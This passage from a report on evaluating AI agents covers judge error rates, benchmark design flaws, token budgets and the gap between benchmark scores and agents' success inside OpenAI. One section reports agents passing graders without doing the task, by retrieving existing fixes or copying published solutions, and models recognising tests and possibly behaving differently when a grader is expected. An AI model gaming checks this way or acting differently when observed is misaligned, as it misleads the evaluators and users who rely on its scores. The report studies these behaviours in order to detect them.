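In the example above, the expert passed 20% of the reports. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-pass rate of 10%, the judge passes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of them. The next table shows the same calculation for a better judge that passes 90% of good work and 10% of bad work.

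| True success rate | Success rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 99% | 89.2% |

The judge makes weak agents look better than they are and strong agents look worse. The measured gap between any two agents is a fifth smaller than the real gap, because the measured rate rises by only 0.8 points (sensitivity minus false-pass rate) for each point of real improvement.

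Wrong rejections add up over repeated runs. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good work at random, a perfect agent passes eight runs in a row only 66% of the time (0.95^8), so its pass^8 score looks like that of an agent that makes mistakes.

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (sensitivity − false-pass rate)

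A reported rate of 14% then becomes (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 5%. But the correction depends on accurate estimates of the error rates. If the evaluator measured the false-pass rate on 50 bad attempts, the 10% estimate has a standard error of about 4 points. This alone gives the corrected success rate a standard error of 5 points, as large as the rate itself. A useful correction for a weak agent may take several hundred expert grades, which removes much of the saving from using a judge.

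METR uses the same formula to adjust for its maintainers' errors, with a sensitivity of 68% and a false-pass rate of zero. If the maintainers also accepted some bad changes, the adjusted scores are too high. With a false-pass rate of 10%, for example, an acceptance rate of 34% would imply a true rate of 41% instead of 50%, and the gap between the share of changes that pass tests and the share that are acceptable would be wider than METR reports.

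The formula also shows how self-preference can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents both succeed half the time and the judge passes 90% of good work from either. If the judge passes 10% of the bad work from one agent but 20% from the agent built on the judge's own model, the agents score 50% and 55%. The correction removes this difference only if the evaluator has measured the judge's errors separately for each agent.

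CHI-Bench's two layers, program checks and a judge, help most by reducing false passes. If the checks let through 20% of bad attempts and the judge lets through 10% of those, only 2% of bad attempts pass. But good attempts can also be rejected by either layer. If the checks pass 99% of good attempts and the judge passes 90% of those, about 89% of good attempts pass.

### Comparison with a professional's work

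Whoever writes a rubric has to say in advance what good work contains. Graders can avoid this by comparing the agent's work with a professional's version of the same task. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), uses 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, collected from professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. The tasks come from their real work, and the products include legal briefs, engineering drawings and nursing care plans. An average task takes a professional about seven hours.

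Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the two versions without knowing which is the AI's, and decide which is better or whether they are equally good. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's version wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the first results, from 2025, at 47.6%. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

This method sets a realistic standard by comparing the AI's work with a human's. A grader who had only the AI's report might reject it for a fault that most professionals' reports share. But the win rate doesn't measure how often the AI's work is acceptable, because the AI can win with unacceptable work if the human's is worse and lose with excellent work if the human's is better. A score of 83% also doesn't show how bad the other 17% were. And graders may recognise the AI's version by its style, in which case the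 comparison is no longer blind.

This method is also expensive, because somebody has to pay a professional to do each task once and then pay others to grade every new model. A comparison takes more than an hour on average, so even the 220 tasks in GDPval's public set require over 220 hours of expert time per model. OpenAI therefore built an automatic grader, which agreed with the human experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 71%. By this measure, the automatic grader is nearly as good as another expert, but the experts disagreed often enough that a single expert's verdict is also uncertain.

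The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, with a language model as the judge. METR suspects that such scores overstate how useful agents are in practice, as SWE-bench's tests do. METR's maintainer study supports this only indirectly, because it covered code alone.

The Remote Labor Index uses a stricter standard. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average, and half took more than 11.5 hours. Graders compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

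Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% on GDPval at almost the same time. Some of the difference comes from the tasks, since the freelance projects are about four times as long on average and often require video, 3D models or other complicated files. The grading also differs, because GDPval's graders choose the better of two pieces of work, while the Remote Labor Index requires work that a client would pay for. Agents have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the 2.5% is a poor guide to what they can do now.

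Graders will often agree on such projects even if they have little skill. If two graders each accepted 2.5% of the work at random, they would agree about 95% of the time, nearly always because both had rejected it. To check the graders properly, an evaluator needs a sample with more good work in it.

### Expert opinion alone

Some work has neither a test nor a professional's version that everyone accepts as good, so experts can only read the result and give their opinion. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task alongside 38 of its hardest software tasks. On the research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Such an observation can be more useful to a developer than a score, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs or whether the next model is 10% better. By September, METR (2026)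 was also using Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which extended METR's time horizons to much longer tasks, includes two kinds of work that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs, and Faisal reports that they considered none of them good enough to use. The graders were well qualified because they design evaluations for a living and would have used the designs themselves.

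The staff still saw clear progress. According to Newsroom America, METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". None of the designs was found to be useful, though. Perhaps a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being one that a researcher would choose to spend time on.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset from the nonprofit Redwood Research that also appears in METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. LMCA covers questions whose answers experts dispute, such as those in decision theory or ethics. Nobody can grade whether a model reaches the right conclusion, but experts can often tell a good argument from a bad one.

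Each item in LMCA pairs a text that defends a position with a critique of that text. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), experts score whether the critique attacks something central to the position, how successful the attack is, whether its claims are correct and whether it is clear. They also score how much of it is "dead weight" unrelated to the criticism and whether it sticks to a single issue, and then give an overall rating. The model rates the same critiques, and its score depends on how close its ratings are to the experts'.

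*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the distance between the two sets of ratings, which run from 0 to 1. If the expert rates the critique's clarity at 0.5 or higher, the loss is

0.5 × |overall| + 0.2 × |centrality × strength| + 0.1 × |clarity| + 0.1 × |correctness| + 0.05 × |dead weight| + 0.05 × |single issue|

where each pair of bars stands for the difference between the model's value and the expert's. For unclear critiques, only the overall rating and clarity count, with half the weight each. Suppose a model overrates a weak critique. It gives 0.7 overall where the expert gave 0.4, 0.6 for centrality times strength where the expert's ratings give 0.4, and 0.9 for correctness instead of 0.7. If the other ratings match, the loss is 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.21. A perfect match has a loss of 0.

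LMCA's scores on Epoch AI's site instead use the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts'. Correlation shows whether the model puts the critiques in the right order but, unlike the loss, not whether it is too generous. A model that rated every critique exactly 0.2 too high would have a perfect correlation but a loss of at least 0.1.

Either way, the experts' ratings take the place of ground truth. The current dataset has 2,140 ratings of 1,461 critiques, so more than half of the critiques have only one rating. When a model disagrees with that single rating, an evaluator can't tell whether the model or the expert is wrong. If a model became better than the experts at judging arguments, its score might fall.

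### Why a trend is hard to establish

A year's progress from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" can't be plotted like METR's time horizons. Verbal grades have an order but no fixed distance between them, so nobody can use them to calculate a doubling time or predict when designs will become good enough to use. Graders' standards can also change as they get used to better work. An evaluator can limit this by mixing old and new designs and hiding which model wrote each one, but must then pay experts to regrade the old ones.

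METR's update also has few judgment tasks, so a model that happens to suit one of them can change the overall impression. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study and especially to quantify (Faisal). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the Princeton reliability metrics, welcomed METR's more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding will take much more work.

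Anthropic holds that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people often confuse being worse at such tasks with improving slowly at them, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. His best example is LMCA, on which models have improved steadily since 2023 and will match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues. He also points to Harvey's benchmark of legal work, where GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any task in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

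These results make it hard to argue that progress is confined to mathematics and code. But both benchmarks have many items and a numerical score, which make a trend measurable, and developers can practise on such tasks more easily than on others. The ability to rate arguments is also easier to measure than the ability to produce good ones, and METR's evaluation-design task requires models to produce work, not just rate it. Todd thinks that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) similarly limited its claim, calling the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

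## What besides the model's ability changes a score?

Two groups can test the same model on the same benchmark and get different scores, even if neither group's grader makes a mistake. The score depends partly on how many tokens the agent may use, which software and machines it runs on, whether the tasks are sound, and how finely the grader scores the results. Some agents also pass tasks without doing them.

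### How much the agent may spend

Every token an agent reads or writes costs money, so evaluators usually set a limit for each task. An agent that reaches the limit fails, even if it was close to finishing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents on its cybersecurity tasks with different token limits. *More compute, more capability* (AISI, July 2026) reports that the best models' 80% time horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

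A low token limit affects long tasks most. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to how long the task takes a person. One simulated cyberattack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

The token limit also changes how fast models appear to improve, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit. With a trend 60% steeper than that, they would double about every three months.

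The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In May, AISI reported that the longest task in this suite would take a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer ones. It also said success rates without the 2.5-million limit were too high to calculate a horizon.

Extra tokens affect scores on other benchmarks very differently. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The table shows the average gain.

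| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (longer coding tasks) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

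Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little because their usual token limits are already high. But going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25%, according to AISI. HealthBench scores hardly improved even though its usual limit is low. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

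Agents in these experiments could also submit several answers, and the best one counted. This raised scores by 6 to 17 points over counting only the first answer, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9 points when the model got no feedback and 25 points when it learned whether each answer was correct. A user without an answer key can't give that feedback or pick the best answer, so these scores measure capability, much as pass@k does. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

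The right limit depends on the purpose. In March, AISI put the average cost of a run with a 50-million limit at around $10, which is cheap for work that would take an expert a day but far too expensive for answering a customer's question. AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of scores across budgets.

### Different machines and harnesses

Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark specifies how much memory and processing power each task should get. Anthropic's machines stopped a run as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's machines allowed brief overruns. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested one Claude model in one harness under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit.

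Giving agents up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented crashes. The share of runs lost to machine faults fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. With more than three times the resources, agents began to solve tasks in ways that the strict limit had ruled out. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of standard software, which can use up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

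The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.5 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

Changing the harness can affect a score more or less than changing the machine. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open models in three harnesses on the same 642 coding tasks. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The first two models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, so their scores had little room to vary. The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, so a token limit that is generous in the first could be tight in the second.

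Technical problems can change which tasks count toward a score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems, while Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page uses 484. An agent that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70%, but its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that many of the remaining failures came from faulty tasks and that some of the answers had been in models' training data.

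OpenAI's audit covered 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Some tests were too narrow, such as one that required a function name the task description never mentioned, so most correct solutions would fail. Others were too wide, such as a set that checked fixes for three bugs when the description covered only one.

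OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 tasks are 16% of the full 500. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models had memorized information about the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the description left out, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for details of the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. The audit shows that answers had leaked, but not how many points this added to each model's score. Leaks and faulty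 tests also make each other worse, since a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects a correct solution from a better programmer.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken.

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 tasks that an audit had flagged, about two hours per task. When they changed a task's instructions, a second engineer had to solve it using only the new instructions. All five systems failed one task until its instructions stated a rule that the tests enforced, and then all five solved it. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired benchmark. Many of the earlier failures were therefore caused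 by flaws in the benchmark, but the repaired version is too easy to rank the best models.

Benchmark makers can catch some of these problems before release. Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist that covers, for example, whether the environment will stay the same, whether agents can access the answers and whether a reference program can solve each task. The errors they measured raised some scores and lowered others. Incomplete tests overstated success by 31 points on KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors. In the browser section of OSWorld, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because live websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

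### When pass or fail is too coarse

A benchmark with sound tasks can still fail to separate the best agents. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argue that much of this problem comes from reducing each run to pass or fail. They put agents in the same tier when a benchmark could not statistically distinguish them. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified form a single tier, with scores from 76% to 80%.

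Errors in the tests make the ranking even less certain. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, while neighbouring agents in the ranking were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Dong and colleagues say that the top ten agents haven't hit a ceiling, because together they solve 91% of the tasks. OpenAI's audit suggests that any single agent may be closer to the ceiling, since some of those solutions may depend on remembered answers.

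A pass mark also hides differences above it. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which competitors try to find the best solution they can. The top ten models fall into three tiers when ranked by contest score. They fall into only one when the pass mark is the median human's score, even though nearly half of all runs beat that score. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separates the newest models into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models then pass none of the contests.

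Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead:

score = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)))

G is 1 if the result passes a basic acceptance test and 0 if it doesn't. J is the quantity that the task measures, J_base is a baseline and J_ref is a strong reference result, such as an expert's. Suppose an agent has to speed up a program that an expert made twice as fast. Then J is the agent's speedup, J_base is 1 (no change) and J_ref is 2.

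| Agent's speedup | Pass or fail against the expert | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 times | 0 | 0.49 |
| 2 times | 1 | 1 |
| 4 times | 1 | 2 |
| 16 times | 1 | 3 |

The logarithm gives the same credit for each doubling. The maximum of 3 stops a single task from dominating the average, which could otherwise happen if the expert barely improved on the baseline.

On ALE-Bench, the graded score restored all three tiers. Dong and colleagues also reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity and then discard it. On one of these tasks, three models passed every time, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for the other two. But the graded score doesn't always help. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scoring separated the top ten into four tiers and the graded score into only three.

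The larger limitation is that most tasks have no such quantity. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks do, and Dong and colleagues found none in samples of 20 to 30 tasks from each of three other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. For example, a login repair either closes the security hole or leaves it open. A market report can be better or worse, but its quality can't be measured in units like seconds or contest points.

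An average rubric score can be used instead of a pass rate, but the choice can change an agent's rank. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, reports both. To pass, a result needs at least 85% overall and no very weak component. The two measures rank agents similarly (a correlation of 0.90), but one agent built on GPT-6 Sol ranks seventeenth by average score and eighth by pass rate. It completes more tasks than you would expect from its average score, which matters to a user who needs finished work.

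Keeping a judge's grades preserves information. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) advises against collapsing them into pass or fail and finds that three grades can be enough, although this depends on its statistical model. But a rubric has a maximum score, so it can't reward work that goes beyond its criteria. On ALE-Bench, a scoring rule that gave partial credit below the median human but no extra credit above it still left the top ten in one tier. Rubric grades also include the judge's errors. The proposed remedy therefore works well for tasks such as speeding up code, but only partly for reports and other work that needs judgment.

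### Passing without doing the task

Agents sometimes satisfy the grader without doing the task, so their scores overstate how useful they are to customers who need the work done.

The effect can be large. In June, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours if such attempts count as failures and at more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a wide 95% interval (13 to 11,400 hours) because several long tasks then have no data. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR detected this behaviour more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

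Counting every attempt that used a shortcut as a failure can be too harsh. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, but Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, found that the model had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successes, or on about 55% of all tasks. When Cursor blocked access to the fixes, the score fell by only 14 points, to 73.0%, which suggests that the model could solve about three quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved a fix by itself. Dan and colleagues found that another model, which had copied the published solution on 351 tasks, still solved 237 of them (68%) without access to it. Repeating the test without the shortcut is therefore more informative than any rule for counting the original attempts.

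Models can also recognise that they are being tested. On the task where GPT-5.2 remembered the release notes, its reasoning also mentioned that hidden tests would check the result. A model that expects a grader might take more care than it would with a customer, or it might concentrate on what the grader is likely to check. Either way, its score is a weaker guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. The size of this effect is hard to measure because evaluators would have to compare the same work with and without signs of a test, and they can't be sure which signs the model notices.

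Evaluators read transcripts to look for both problems. Anthropic defines a transcript as the complete record of an attempt, including the agent's reasoning, its use of tools and the results. Evaluators look for successes that the recorded work can't explain, signs that the agent accessed material outside the task, and remarks about tests or graders. Long runs produce too much text for people to read in full, so Cursor built an agent to read the transcripts first. Patterns in the scores can also show evaluators where to look. For example, Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds only on the hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

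Transcripts can also expose faulty tasks. When Dan and colleagues had a language model examine failed runs, it flagged 39 suspect tasks that a comparison of the instructions with the tests had missed. But a transcript that shows no problems doesn't prove that the result is valid, because a reviewer can miss a shortcut and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. METR also says the wording of the instructions may affect how often agents cheat, so a low rate of cheating in one setup may not hold in another.

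### What a score report should state

Published scores are often hard to compare, even when they come from the same company. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. Only about a third of the agent results in a card used the same benchmark version, tasks and harness as the results in the card for the developer's previous leading model. Zhu and colleagues found gaps in the reporting for all ten benchmarks they assessed, and for eight, the reporting didn't mention weaknesses in the benchmark's design.

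A useful report gives another group enough detail to repeat the test or to work out why their own result differs. The table lists what such a report should contain, with invented examples.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and harness | Exact versions, reasoning effort, tools and internet access |
| Tasks | Version 2 of the benchmark, 484 of 500 tasks, with reasons for leaving out 16 |
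| Machines | Memory guaranteed to each run, the level at which a run stops, and the time limit |
| Token budget | 58% success at 1 million tokens, 67% at 3 million and 71% at 10 million |
| Answers allowed | One submission, with no feedback |
| Repeated runs | Five runs per task, the 95% interval, and the share of tasks solved in all five |
| Grader | Test program or judge, with its measured error rates |
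| Known faults | Twelve tasks with doubtful tests, and the score without them |
| Transcript review | How many runs the reviewers read, what they flagged and how they counted it |

The number of runs matters even when nothing else changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. A reader also needs a simple baseline, such as the score of an agent that does nothing, which was surprisingly high on τ-bench's airline tasks.

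A group that can't reproduce a setup exactly can still link its results to earlier ones by running a few of the same agents in its own setup. Dong and colleagues tried this with an older half and a harder half of ALE-Bench. Rerunning three reference agents linked the two halves almost as accurately as rerunning every old model, with a difference of 1 to 3 points.

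## How far does performance in real use fall short of benchmark scores?

Agents succeed less often in real use than their benchmark scores suggest. The best public evidence comes from OpenAI, which tracks how often agents complete work its own researchers give them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without anyone stepping in during October 2026. Projecting from benchmark scores gives about 87% for tasks of that length (calculated below). But the two figures count tasks, time and success differently, so the agents' weaknesses probably explain only part of the gap.

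### Tasks from OpenAI's own researchers

OpenAI published its first figures in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). They cover the coding agents that members of its research organisation use in their daily work, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, and an AI agent judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Even so, in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months, a person corrected or redirected the agent at least once.

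A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. The table shows its estimates of how often agents succeeded without intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so these rates don't continue the September series.

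Success also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users).

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports the 25% rate of success without intervention as a 75% failure rate, which overstates how often agents fail. An agent that finishes the job after a researcher corrects it once has needed intervention, but it hasn't failed. Researchers may also step in because they have changed their minds about what they want.

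An intervention matters more when nobody is watching the agent closely. A developer watching one agent may hardly notice making a one-sentence correction. But according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), each OpenAI researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day in October, and more than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Nobody can follow that much work closely, so the rate without intervention is more useful here.

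Agents that succeed less than half the time can still be very useful. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents. If researchers can recognise a failed attempt quickly, they lose little by starting another.

### How the grading affects these rates

The September figures include only tasks for which OpenAI could find a ground-truth outcome, and its graphs exclude tasks the classifier labelled uncertain. This favours work with a clear recorded result, such as a repaired program that passes its tests, over choices of research direction.

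Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks that are easy to check and 100 that are hard to check, and the agent succeeds on 60 of the first group and 30 of the second. Its true success rate is 45%. If the classifier can determine whether the agent succeeded on only 90 of the easy tasks and 20 of the hard ones, and the success rate within each group stays the same, it counts 54 + 6 = 60 successes in 110 tasks, which gives a measured success rate of 55%.

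The possible error grows with the share of tasks left out. If the classifier leaves out a share u of the tasks and reports a success rate s on the rest, the rate on all tasks lies somewhere between

s(1 − u) and s(1 − u) + u

The reported rate of 46% leaves out a fifth of the tasks, so the rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The lower half of that range is more likely if agents do worse on work that is hard to check. OpenAI's researchers seem to think they do. In interviews for the November report, they criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

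OpenAI also dropped any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This makes the trend less noisy, but unusual kinds of work are the most likely to be dropped.

The classifier can be wrong even when its confidence is high. If it passes 90% of good work and 10% of bad work, like the judge in an earlier example, the correction formula only lowers the 46% to 45%. But it raises the rate for monitoring from 79% to 86% and lowers the rate for serving code from 25% to 19%. The true difference between the two kinds of work may therefore be larger than reported. It could also be smaller, if the classifier passes bad monitoring work more often than bad code.

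### Better agents or different tasks

Success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, but OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

A change in the mix of work could raise the overall success rate substantially even if agents did not improve. Suppose their success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks. If monitoring makes up 10% of the tasks researchers delegate, the overall rate is about 30%. If its share grows to 40%, the overall rate rises to about 47%.

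OpenAI found changes of this kind. When it sorted agents' text output by type of work, monitoring was among the categories that grew most noticeably between January and August. But researchers also delegated longer and higher-level tasks, which should lower success rates. Planning research remained a tiny share of the output. The doubling is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's researchers get more finished work from agents, but weaker evidence of how much the models improved.

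Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on the tasks researchers chose to delegate, so the two figures can't be used to compare the reliability of the companies' agents.

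### Naam's comparison with benchmark projections

Google has also released data on how its staff use AI, in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist and author Ramez Naam (2026) compares Google's and OpenAI's data with forecasts based on benchmarks, and argues that the forecasts greatly overstate how long a task agents can handle in real research. At 80% success, the time horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

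The projections start from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes for a model from its results on many benchmarks. A forecaster works out how METR time horizon rises with ECI score among models that have both, then uses that relationship to estimate the time horizons of models that METR hasn't measured.

Naam also projects that the best models will have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons must then be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. If his ratios of 33 and 41 use the same internal horizons, they are based on projections of about 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

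| 80% time horizon | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inside OpenAI | 12 minutes | Estimated from staff use |
| Inside Google | 9 minutes | Estimated from staff use |
| OpenAI's models, from benchmarks | 6.6 hours | Projected from the ECI |
| Google's models, from benchmarks | 6.2 hours | Projected from the ECI |
| Best models, from benchmarks | 26.7 hours | Projected from the ECI |

All five figures, including the 12 minutes, are estimates from fitted curves, not direct observations. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two October rates gives a figure close to the 12 minutes. The middle of the two-to-four-hour band is about 2.8 hours on a logarithmic scale, and the middle of the next band is twice that. The success rates of 46% and 35% correspond to odds of 0.85 and 0.54 to 1, so doubling the length multiplies the odds by 0.63. This gives a slope of 0.66, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours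 and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

This 80% horizon is less than a seventh as long as the shortest tasks in the two bands. It is also so sensitive to small errors that rounding the two percentages to whole numbers can move it anywhere between about 12 and 21 minutes. Rates for shorter tasks would give a firmer estimate.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The same fit for March and October suggests that this conclusion depends heavily on the choice of the 80% threshold.

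| Horizon inside OpenAI | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's central estimate of 3.6 months but close to the upper end of its range, 4.9 months. At 80%, the horizon hardly grew, because success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, making the fitted curve shallower. If that pattern is real, it supports Naam's point about reliability, since users who need 80% success gained little. But there are only two data points per month, too few to establish the shape of a curve.

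A ratio of 33 also makes the difference in success rates sound larger than it is. With a slope of 0.6, which METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, an agent with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours has a 50% horizon of about 66 hours. The next table compares the success rates predicted by that curve with OpenAI's October rates.

| Time a person would need | Predicted from benchmarks | Observed at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
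| 2–4 hours | 87% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 81% | 35% |

On a shallow curve, success falls so slowly as tasks get longer that an agent's horizon has to shrink enormously before its success rate on a three-hour task halves. The two tables show the same gap, but the success rates are more useful to someone deciding whether to delegate a three-hour task.

Naam makes the same comparison with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress accelerates towards superintelligence, and gets ratios of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google. The ratios show how far the scenario is from his internal estimates, but they add no evidence about the gap between benchmarks and real use, because the scenario is a forecast.

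### How much of the gap may come from the comparison

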